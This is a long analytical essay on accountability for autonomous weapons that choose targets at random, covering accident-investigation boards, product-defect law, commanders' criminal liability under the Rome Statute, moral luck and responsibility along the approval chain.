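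The software "didn't randomize", according to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). It picked petitions in the order they were stored on the hard drives, so 98 percent of the winners came from the first two days. The same error explains the other 2 percent, whose later petitions had filled gaps left on the drives during busy periods.

The contractor had tested only whether the program gave each region the right limit and produced the correct total. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) adds that the responsible office had dropped a commercial package that had worked for years and left its own independent testers out of the project.

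Some of the 22,000 winners who had seen their results sued to keep them. The court ruled against them because the rules required a random order, and the first draw had not produced one.

People outside the government helped expose both faults because the results were public. Few outsiders will see a weapon's draws, so a board itself has to examine the draws from the whole fleet, including those on sorties where nothing went wrong.

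### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. Patriot isn't designed to make random choices, but investigators still had to decide whether the cause was rare bad luck or a more basic problem.

One possible cause was a broken transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft as friendly. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* called this unlikely because there had been three separate cases. Repeated accidents make a shared cause more likely, but the F-16 incident is weak evidence of a fault in Patriot because the aircraft did the shooting.

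The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of Patriot friendly fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war, but it identified three broad problems. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defenses. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war it faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

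These findings come closest to showing that the approval was a mistake, since the operating rules were poorly suited to the war. The U.S. Army responded by changing hardware, software and tactics. A board can likewise recommend fixes before it knows exactly how an accident happened.

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depended on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the rate unacceptable at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could cause an accident. The rate per friendly sortie was about 1 in 20,000. An accident investigation board should use the unit of exposure in the original requirement, so that nobody can choose a more favorable one after the accident.

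### Defects in manufacture and in design

Under US product law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect if it follows the design but the design isn't reasonably safe. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which many courts follow, the test for a design defect is whether a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Courts weigh the harm the alternative would have avoided against its cost and any loss of performance. Some states add or substitute a test of whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, which is hard to apply to a weapon.

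By extension, software that chooses the lane with probability 1 in 100 instead of the approved 1 in 10,000 resembles a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the intended design. A court might still see it as a design defect, because every copy of the software has the same error. If the approved probability was itself a bad choice, that corresponds to a design defect.

Whether harm came from an unlucky draw or a design defect can decide who pays for it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court gave contractors a defense against claims over the design of military equipment. The defense applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. An approved probability distribution would probably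 count as a precise specification, so a contractor could use the defense if its software followed the distribution, but probably not if the software departed from it.

For the market lane, the obvious alternative design is the same policy without the lane. In the route game, taking the lane instead of one of the other two roads avoids an average ambush loss of at most 2.9. Over 10,000 sorties, the policy chooses the lane about once, so the lane saves the army less than the loss from a single ambush on road B, which is 4. It also injures one trader. Removing the lane would have taken minutes, so the army should have done it unless it considers that injury less serious than the small loss avoided.

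Removing road B would be much harder to justify. The vehicle would have to take road A every day, and its average loss would rise from 2.9 to 10 once the enemy noticed. If people are at risk on road B, the board should look for smaller changes, such as a lower speed or different hours.

Sparrow and colleagues similarly distinguish between problems nobody can fix, problems designers can reduce only by making something else worse, and problems a better design would remove. They discuss a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the company had put a comfortable ride ahead of caution about objects that might be harmless. If so, the car probably behaved as intended, and the fault was in the company's priorities.

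If the software could choose among thousands of paths, it would be unfair to expect the authority to have studied every one. But the designers could have ranked the paths by expected harm and shown the authority the worst hundred. If the lane would have been on that list, the authority could have rejected it before the accident. That would answer defenders of the approval who object that the lane looks like an obvious mistake only in hindsight.

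### Why "the dice did it" is no answer

A replay and redraws may show that the vehicle selected the lane fairly, with the approved probability. This is good evidence against faulty software, but it can't distinguish an unlucky draw from a bad approval. The lane had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a million more draws. The board has to examine why the lane was approved as an option.

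An accident can also add evidence about the design by showing how much harm an option causes. If the authority expected one injury in the lane and the vehicle injured 12 people, the authority may have underestimated the harm even though the probability was right.

### A procedure for the board

The board could work in this order:

1. Stop all vehicles with the same software, and preserve the logs of the whole fleet.
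2. Choose investigators from outside the unit, the program office and the manufacturer. Green and colleagues recommend independent panels because hospital managers may prefer to blame one bad employee. A program office has a similar reason to prefer bad luck.
3. Check the software, seed and log for tampering, and compare the sortie with the approved conditions.
4. Replay the decision and redraw it. The engineers should get the accident log mixed in with nine ordinary ones, without knowing which is which, so that they don't look harder for faults in that one.
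5. Write down the suspected fault and the events to count, then count them across the fleet, along with the clean sorties.
6. Look for a reasonable alternative design, even if the earlier steps found nothing wrong.
7. Decide whether the fleet can return to service, and under what conditions.

The count in step 5 should include near misses, which the Arms Control Association lists among the events that the Senate's proposed repository would track. If one trip in ten down the lane hurt someone, trips down it would be ten times as common as injuries, and about 44 sorties that avoided the lane would be as strong evidence against the fault as 463 sorties without an injury.

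Whether to keep the fleet grounded depends on what would replace it. Suppose crewed trucks would injure someone on 1 sortie in 1,000. If *d* is the chance that the software is faulty, the random vehicles are more dangerous than the trucks when

0.01*d* + 0.0001(1 − *d*) > 0.001,

which is true if *d* is above about 9 percent. After an accident on the first sortie, *d* is 84 percent, so the fleet should stay grounded. About 400 clean runs on a test range would bring *d* below 9 percent. If no trucks are available and the outpost is running out of food, the army may have to accept a higher figure.

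Even at the original 5 percent, the expected rate was about 6 injuries in 10,000 sorties, six times the approved rate. An authority enforcing its own limit would have asked for more evidence before the first sortie.

A full grounding isn't always necessary. If the only plausible fault occurs in fog when the bridge is out, the army can ban sorties in those conditions and let the rest continue. If the board finds tampering, each vehicle should stay in the depot until someone has checked its software and keys. If the lane should not have been approved, the fleet should wait until the designers have removed it, however small its probability, because that will take less time than the rest of the inquiry.

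## Criminal liability of commanders for a harmful draw

Whether a commander is criminally liable for a harmful draw depends largely on what the commander knew and wanted, even if an investigation board finds that the software drew fairly from the approved distribution. The main rules are in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), and in Additional Protocol I. Neither mentions random choice, and there is no case to go by. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reported that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system.

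A commander can be guilty of ordering or launching a criminal attack or, under the doctrine of command responsibility, of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The ICC considered both kinds of guilt in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2009 the pre-trial judges refused to try Bemba as a perpetrator, because the evidence didn't show he had known that the crimes would happen, and sent him to trial for command responsibility instead. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they disagreed with the finding that he had done too little to control his troops.

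If a machine carries out the attack, prosecutors probably can't fall back on command responsibility in this way.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for prosecution. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I impose similar duties. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent.

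In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit a machine. The doctrine requires a relationship between people, and the signs of effective control that the Bemba trial judges listed include the power to promote, remove and discipline. It also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no intentions. Finally, a commander has to be able to punish the subordinate or refer the case to prosecutors, and reprogramming a drone is hardly punishment.

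Two other lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias, disagree. They point out that commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it, or restrict where and when it operates, much as they can with soldiers. They also argue that it's enough for the weapon to carry out the prohibited act, because a superior can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that commanders withdraw and limit every kind of weapon, and that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have the required mental state.

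In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to ensure that the systems were properly designed, tested and monitored, just as they train and supervise soldiers, but only people would be punished. The negligence standard would then apply to commanders, and Scharf and Bazzy would extend it to developers and procurement officers who in practice control part of the system. The analogy is an attractive way to describe a commander's duties, but a court would still need an underlying crime.

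Deliberate randomness makes command responsibility a worse fit for autonomous weapons in one respect. The doctrine is mostly for subordinates who break the rules, but a weapon that makes a fair draw from its approved distribution has operated as ordered. If what it did was criminal, the crime was in giving the order, so prosecutors should charge the person who gave it.

The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate commits a crime. For example, Article 28 applies if an operator deliberately uses the weapon to attack civilians and the commander learns of it and does nothing.

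### What the commander has to know or want

Criminal lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*. Four forms of it matter here:

- **Purpose.** A commander shells a bus because they want to kill the passengers, even though the gun will probably miss.
- **Knowledge.** A commander destroys a full bus only to block a road. The commander doesn't want the passengers dead but knows that they will die.
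- **Recklessness.** A commander hears that families may be sheltering in a warehouse, has time to check, and shells it without checking.
- **Dolus eventualis.** A commander realizes that families may be in the warehouse and accepts that they will die if they are.

Recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a concept from countries such as Germany, are close. A reckless commander may still hope that the warehouse is empty, while *dolus eventualis* requires the commander to have been willing to accept deaths. A commander who never considered that anyone might die is at most negligent.

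Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers have argued for years about whether those words cover conscious risk-taking.

The Yugoslavia tribunal instead interpreted Additional Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, the judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. They also held that indiscriminate attacks can count as attacks on civilians, which matters because neither treaty has a separate crime for every indiscriminate attack. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the ICC has since taken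 the same approach to indiscriminate attacks in the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda.

At first the ICC also seemed willing to punish risk-taking. In 2007 its pre-trial judges accepted *dolus eventualis* in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whose forces recruited children. They added that if the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly or expressly accepted it.

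Other judges rejected this two years later in the Bemba case. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) explains that the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) held that awareness of a mere possibility or probability was not enough. The trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, wrote in 2014 that it must be nearly impossible for the accused to foresee that the consequence will not occur. Later that year, the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014) settled on "virtual certainty", which remains the court's standard.

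### Four commanders

Suppose an armed drone picks one of 20 stretches of road at random and attacks the fuel trucks it finds there. Sometimes its sensors mistake a bus for a truck, and on one sortie it kills the passengers. The commander didn't want this to happen. These are the likely results, though no court has decided such a case:

| What the commander knew | ICC: virtual certainty | Recklessness |
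|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting civilians | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| A 1 in 10 chance | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance, nearly all from one stretch that was easy to remove | Not guilty | Arguable |
| A warning from the field that the drone attacks buses | Depends on the warning | Probably guilty |

If the chance of a harmful draw on a sortie was 1 in 10,000, the commander correctly expected that the sortie would almost certainly harm no civilians. Recklessness usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, and this risk is small. It is probably also justified if the target is worth attacking and there is no safer way to attack it.

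A 1 in 10 chance of harm is a large risk, but it is far from virtual certainty. Prosecutors at the ICC would have to persuade the judges that the commander was really attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal drew that conclusion about Milan Martić from the inaccuracy of the rockets fired at Zagreb and his knowledge of it, but those rockets could have landed almost anywhere in a crowded city. One mistake in ten by a drone that otherwise finds trucks is weaker evidence that the commander was attacking civilians.

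Scharf and Bazzy describe a real system with a similar figure, an Israeli program called Lavender that recommended people as targets in Gaza. It came into wide use once its accuracy reached a reported 90 percent, although an intelligence source said the numbers depended on who counted as a Hamas operative. People approved the strikes, but according to Bo, one source told the magazine +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each target. Experts have not agreed on what error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate, and Bo asks whether it would be 50 percent or 70 percent.

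Suppose the drone chooses a stretch beside a bus station on 1 sortie in 1,000 and hits a bus on one in ten of those sorties. The total risk is the same 1 in 10,000, so the result at the ICC should be the same. But the commander could have had the stretch deleted in minutes, and the 19 other stretches would have kept the drone's choice unpredictable to the enemy. That makes the risk much harder to justify, and a court might call it reckless. The defense would answer that 1 in 10,000 isn't a substantial risk, whatever the reason for taking it.

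The timing of the draw also matters. If the drone chooses its road before takeoff and the commander sees that it has picked the bus station, a commander who doesn't cancel is now knowingly taking a 1 in 10 risk. An early draw therefore gives prosecutors a stronger case against that commander.

The result would also change if the commander had left the bus station in the draw because they wanted buses to be hit. In most national legal systems, a person who acts with that purpose is guilty even if success was very unlikely. Greipl reports that most scholars read Article 30 the same way, but a minority think it requires near-certainty as well as purpose. The minority view seems wrong, because it would let a commander order the murder of civilians and escape conviction by making the order depend on a lottery.

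Suppose the unit reports that the drone has attacked buses on two of its first 40 sorties. If the approved figure of 1 in 10,000 were right, the chance of at least two such attacks would be about 1 in 130,000, so the commander can no longer rely on that figure. Sending the drone out again without an investigation looks reckless. For the ICC, the content of the report matters more. Learning that mistakes are more common than expected doesn't make the next one virtually certain, but learning that the drone attacks every bus with a roof tank might, if the commander then sends it to a road full of such buses.

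The warning might also come during an attack. Bo considers an operator who is watching the screen, sees the risk to a bus and doesn't stop the weapon. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, and most national systems treat failing to act as equivalent to acting when there is a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. The duty to suspend an attack under Article 57 of the Protocol could count as the required duty to act, but violating Article 57 isn't in itself a war crime.

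If the operator's failure is a crime, command responsibility can apply again. A commander who knew, or should have known from the unit's reports, that operators were letting such attacks go ahead could be liable for not stopping them.

### The aggregation argument

The ICC's standard seems to protect anyone who approves a weapon with a low failure probability. But that person usually approves thousands of sorties at once, so a prosecutor could argue:

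1. The commander approved a campaign of 50,000 sorties.
2. On each sortie, the drone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing civilians.
3. The chance of at least one such event was therefore over 99 percent.
4. The commander had read the approval file and knew this.
5. Under Article 30, a person who knows that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events intends it.
6. The commander therefore intended to kill civilians.

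A commander does not have to foresee which sortie will go wrong or who will die. Greipl points out that someone who fires at a group without aiming at anyone in particular intends to harm whoever is hit. The shooter in this example wants to hit someone, but the same seems true of a person who only knows that someone will be hit.

The obvious objection is that prosecutors charge individual attacks rather than whole campaigns, and before each sortie the commander could be 99.99 percent sure that no civilians would die. The argument also makes guilt depend on how the commander divides the approvals. If the same campaign were approved in 100 batches of 500 sorties, each batch would have only a 5 percent chance of harming civilians.

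Prosecutors can reasonably reply that dividing the approval into batches won't help the commander if judges can look at the whole plan, as they did in Lubanga's case. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Prosecutor v. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo*, the trial judges convicted him because carrying out the plan would almost certainly involve the crime in the ordinary course of events. They didn't ask how likely his forces were to recruit a child on a particular day. Galić's case also concerned a campaign, with individual shellings and shootings as examples.

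The comparison with Lubanga has limits. His forces recruited children to build an army, so the crime was part of how the plan worked, but the drone campaign would work just as well, or better, if the drone never hit a bus.

A more serious objection is that, under this argument, every general who has fought a long artillery campaign would be guilty of a crime. Anyone who orders 50,000 shells fired knows that some will land on houses. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Bo quotes, makes the same point about missiles. In a long war, a normally reliable missile will probably malfunction and kill civilians, and its operator commits no crime if they "did not suspect that it might malfunction".

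Prosecutors might answer that Heller's operator suspected nothing and is therefore innocent, while the drone's commander had the probability in writing. But this argument doesn't clear the general, who also knows that some shells go astray.

The better reply is to narrow the argument. Premise 5 concerns intent, but killing civilians in war isn't always a crime. The Rome Statute criminalizes intentionally directing attacks at civilians, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Gunners who aim at a barracks and expect little civilian harm commit neither crime if a shell goes astray. If a prosecutor adds up the civilian deaths from 50,000 sorties, the defense can add up the military advantage from those sorties too. Bo adds that the charge of attacking civilians currently requires direct intent, so knowing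 that some will die may not be enough.

The argument therefore fails against the commander of the drone that sometimes mistakes a bus for a truck, at least when mistakes are rare, but it becomes more plausible as they become more common. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked were not fighters, the list would include 3,700 civilians. Someone who approves strikes on the whole list knows that it includes many civilians, which makes it harder to say that the attacks are directed only at fighters.

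The aggregation argument is strongest when the system can select an unlawful target. Suppose the commander knows that the target list includes a working clinic, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected on each sortie. Over 50,000 sorties, the commander has in effect ordered about five attacks on the clinic, on random dates. Ordering pilots to attack it five times on dates they choose would clearly be criminal, and it's hard to see why choosing the dates at random should make a difference. Here the intent comes from putting the clinic on the list or knowingly leaving it there. The aggregation argument only rules out the excuse that the commander never expected the clinic to be selected.

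### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it on purpose, but nobody is guilty. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) identifies the problem as the lack of a human with the required *mens rea*.

Heller thinks the gap is not unusual, because soldiers also make honest mistakes that aren't crimes, such as attacking a vehicle they believe to be a tank. In Heller's view, the gap should worry us only if it's larger than the existing one, and machines may make fewer mistakes. Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors, and that people shouldn't accept the existing gap as inevitable. When software, analysts and commanders all contribute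 to a strike, each can blame the others. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to whether the risks were foreseeable.

Others doubt that existing law can adapt so easily. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, concludes that neither using command responsibility nor splitting responsibility among several people would work, and that a human has to control the choice of target and the decision to attack. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the ICC's narrow reading of Article 30. The question is also becoming more practical, as JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them.

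One proposed solution is strict liability, which would allow courts to convict a commander without proof of a guilty mental state. For a random policy, this would mean convicting commanders for unlucky draws. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability and propose treating the commander as an accessory to the machine's crime. They rely on the Katanga case, in which the ICC convicted the defendant as an accessory for knowingly contributing to a group's attack on a village. But Justice in Conflict cites the same case as evidence that the court refuses to punish risk-taking. Both readings have some basis, because the judges kept the strict test for perpetrators but convicted Katanga under a separate rule on helping a group. That rule requires the helper to know that the group intends to commit the crime. A drone has no intentions, so the accessory proposal runs into the same difficulty as command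 responsibility.

Allowing convictions for *dolus eventualis* or recklessness would close some of the gap. Greipl thinks it would also push users and developers to agree on clear standards of care. But Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that most cases would not meet even these lower standards. Working with a machine changes what people notice and understand, so they often don't grasp the particular risk well enough to have accepted it.

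Deliberate randomness mostly removes this obstacle. The commander of a drone with an approved distribution has signed a document that lists the options and their probabilities, so nobody has to reconstruct what the commander might have understood about a neural network. Under the 2007 Lubanga decision, which required clear or express acceptance when the risk was low, the signature could have been important evidence for the prosecution.

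Under the ICC's current standard, the same document helps the defense. It proves that the commander knew about the risk, but also had good reason to expect no harm on that sortie. It could help even against a charge of recklessness if it explains why the risk was worth taking. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues call for a broad international forum to decide how much risk from such weapons is tolerable. Nobody has set such a limit yet, but a commander who stayed within one would be hard to convict of recklessness.

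So randomness narrows the gap where courts punish recklessness, and where the approved options include an unlawful target. It does little to narrow the gap for ordinary low-probability accidents at the ICC, where the obstacle is the legal standard, not a lack of evidence. The Yugoslavia tribunal has closed, so the recklessness standard now matters mainly in national courts, which can also apply their own laws on manslaughter or neglect of duty.

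This advantage depends on commanders reading what they sign. An officer who signs without reading may lack the knowledge required for a charge of launching a criminal attack, and so face less legal risk than a colleague who reads carefully. Scharf and Bazzy worry about the same incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. A commander's checklist that identifies the worst option should therefore also require the commander to explain in writing, in their own words, why they accept it.

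## Moral blame for chance outcomes, and the responsibility of approvers and states

Two commanders, Hall and Reed, approve identical copies of the drone that attacks fuel trucks on a randomly chosen stretch of road. Nearly all the risk to civilians comes from the stretch beside the bus station, where the drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance per sortie of hitting a bus. Both commanders have read this figure, and each launches one sortie. Hall's drone destroys two fuel trucks, while Reed's randomly selects the stretch beside the bus station, hits a bus and kills 12 passengers.

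A criminal court would ask what each commander knew and intended, which was the same for both. Whether Reed deserves more moral blame than Hall is a separate question.

### Hall and Reed compared

It seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the control principle. It follows that two people deserve the same blame if they differ only in things beyond their control. Hall and Reed differ only by a random number that neither could influence, so on this view they deserve equal blame.

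Nagel (1979) pointed out in *Moral Luck* that people often judge differently in practice. A truck driver who kills a child through no fault of their own will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach themselves for. If the driver had neglected to have the brakes checked, and that contributed to the death, they will blame themselves for killing the child. An equally negligent driver who encounters no child will blame themselves only for missing the brake check.

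In this pattern of judgment, luck affects blame only if someone was already at fault. If Hall and Reed had good reason to accept the risk, neither is to blame, however many passengers died. But they could have had the bus station deleted in minutes, so both were arguably careless, and most people would blame Reed for 12 deaths and Hall for a poor decision. Nagel described this way of judging without defending it, and compared it to strict liability, which "seems irrational as a moral position". He didn't think the control principle solved the problem either, because people don't control their characters or circumstances, and applying it everywhere would leave almost nobody to blame for anything.

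Bernard Williams, whose paper prompted Nagel's, argued that the outcome of a gamble can determine whether it was justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains the argument through a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Nobody can foresee whether he has the talent, so in Williams's view only success can make the choice rational. Failure counts against the choice if the bad luck comes from within the project, such as a lack of talent, but not if a freak accident ends his career.

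The drone's random draw comes from within the project, since its designers put it there. Williams's account would therefore justify Hall's approval but not Reed's, which is hard to accept because they signed copies of the same document. Critics reply that a decision's justification depends on the information available at the time, and here the file contained the odds. Williams's defenders could say that his argument was only about gambles whose odds nobody can estimate, but then it doesn't apply to Hall and Reed.

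Williams's idea of *agent-regret* is more useful. A driver who kills a child through no fault of their own should still feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't, and should want to make amends. Reed, too, has reason to face the families and press for compensation, while Hall has no families to face. This explains why the two seem so different without implying that Reed is guiltier. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman makes a similar point by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, Reed is responsible for more things than Hall but is not more blameworthy.

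In experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who compared two scenarios differing only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Members of an inquiry into the bus strike will normally see only Reed's file. They could guard against this effect by having someone who doesn't know the outcome assess the file alongside Hall's.

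In ordinary life a bad result is some evidence of carelessness, so it makes sense to look more closely at people who cause harm. But Reed and Hall approved the same odds, so the bad result is no evidence that Reed was more careless than Hall.

### Lewis's penal lottery

*The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (David Lewis, 1989) looks for a reason to punish successful attempts more severely than failed ones. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, and the law punishes Dee far more severely. Lewis found that the usual grounds for punishment, such as desert, deterrence and protecting the public, apply equally to both.

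Lewis then imagined an open lottery. Anyone who wrongfully exposes a victim to an 80 percent risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and is executed for drawing a short straw or freed for drawing a long one. Lewis changed this system one step at a time. Officials could draw the straws before the trial. They could give the winners a short prison sentence instead of freeing them. They could replace the straws with a reenactment of the crime, and execute the criminal if the stand-in victim dies. Or they could let the original crime serve as its own reenactment, so that the criminal loses if the real victim dies. This last version is the existing practice. Lewis claimed that none of the steps made the system less just, which would mean that punishing Dee more than Dum is just if the open lottery is.

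The argument gives no reason to punish commanders who approved a risk properly, since they did nothing wrong. But if leaving the bus station in was careless enough to punish, the software's random number helps determine both whether the passengers die and whether the commander goes to prison. In Lewis's open version, Hall and Reed would each draw from 10,000 straws, one of them short. Lewis thought the existing practice had the advantage that courts don't have to measure the risk. Much of that advantage disappears with a random policy, because the approval file already records the risk.

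Lewis presented the dispute over fairness as a dialogue. One side argues that people who face the same odds are treated equally, and that states already expose soldiers and firefighters to unequal fates. The other replies that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, and that the state makes itself complicit in the results of chance. Lewis thought the first side was winning the argument, but he suspected that the practice was unjust anyway and could not say why.

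An army has a practical reason to avoid such a lottery. Lewis left open how well it would deter people, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of prison seems unlikely to make many officers read their files. It would probably work better to reprimand everyone who leaves an easily removable danger in place, Hall as well as Reed, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow who wrote about testing) argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause. In his example, an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents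 for what their grown children do. The commander ordered its use but didn't control its choice of target. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to fully control but not mature enough to take the blame.

Critics have attacked several parts of this:

- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for the machine in advance.
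- *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If it doesn't really decide, the people behind it do.
- The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up the objection that there is nobody suitable to punish, and looks for reasons to punish the machine itself.

One worry about the blank check is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it. A general who volunteers to answer for anything a learning machine might do could end up as a paid scapegoat. An approved distribution is a better basis for blame because the person who signs it can see every option and refuse any of them.

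Sparrow's argument mostly doesn't apply to deliberate randomness. Sparrow writes that "mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy" and compares using a weapon that is only unpredictable to firing artillery, where the commander stays responsible for shells that go astray. People put the bus station on the list and gave it a probability, so the drone doesn't choose it for reasons of its own. The argument applies better to the learned software that mistakes buses for trucks, but Hall and Reed had a measured error rate for that too.

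One of Sparrow's objections to anti-personnel mines is more troubling, because it also seems to apply to weapons that pick their targets at random. Nobody takes responsibility for deciding who a mine kills. Which people die is an accident, and Sparrow argues that this disrespects the value of their lives. Sparrow also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and the reasons for it, and being told that the target was chosen at random is a poor answer.

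The approver can give a better answer if there was a good reason to attack every target on the list. The random number then determined only where and on what day the attack came. The bus passengers' relatives would want to know why the drone was allowed to search beside a bus station, and neither Hall nor Reed has a good answer.

### Responsibility along the approval chain

Hall and Reed weren't the only people involved. Many people can help cause a death without all being answerable for it, and Justice in Conflict likewise distinguishes causing harm from being legally responsible for it. A fair way to assign moral responsibility is to ask what each person could have known and changed.

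| Role | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the probability limit | How much harm the whole fleet would be allowed to do | The limit, and whether each option gets its own |
| Tests | How often each option causes harm | Which options to force, and what to report |
| Reviews the law | Whether each option would be lawful | The conditions of use, and which options to reject |
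| Approves | Everything in the file, including the worst option | Any option or probability |
| Launches | The weather, who is nearby, recent incidents | Whether to launch, and where |

Each of them can do their job, miss the danger to the bus station, and truthfully say that finding it was someone else's responsibility. The official who sets the limit allows 1 strike on civilians in 10,000 sorties and doesn't ask where those strikes would happen. The testers confirm that the drone meets this limit. The lawyer finds that fuel trucks are lawful targets on every stretch of road. The approver sees a passed test and a favorable legal opinion, and the officer who launches the drone sees a signed approval.

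More signatures may therefore add little protection. If five people independently check a list and each has a 60 percent chance of noticing a bad option, all five miss it 1 percent of the time. If each relies on the others and the chance falls to 20 percent, all five miss it 33 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for one careful person working alone.

Long delays between approval and a strike make this worse. Suppose a unit flies 1,000 sorties a year and its approving officer serves for three years. The chance of a bus strike in that time is only about 26 percent, so most approvers will have moved on before one happens. People will then be angry at whoever launched the drone that day, who probably had the least power to change the list.

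It would help to name one person to justify each option, or each rule that generates options if there are thousands. That person's name should stay on the file after they change jobs. The others remain responsible for their own failures, because sharing responsibility doesn't reduce each person's blame. If the tester hid the results for the bus station, the approver's carelessness doesn't excuse the tester. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says the importance of administrative accountability is overlooked. Inquiries and ordinary discipline suit this chain of testers and approvers well, since they can deal with a careless approval before anyone is hurt.

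### When the state is responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) argues that an autonomous weapon's actions count as those of the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a gun or to a soldier. If those actions break international law, the state owes full reparation, which may include restoring what it damaged, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologizing.

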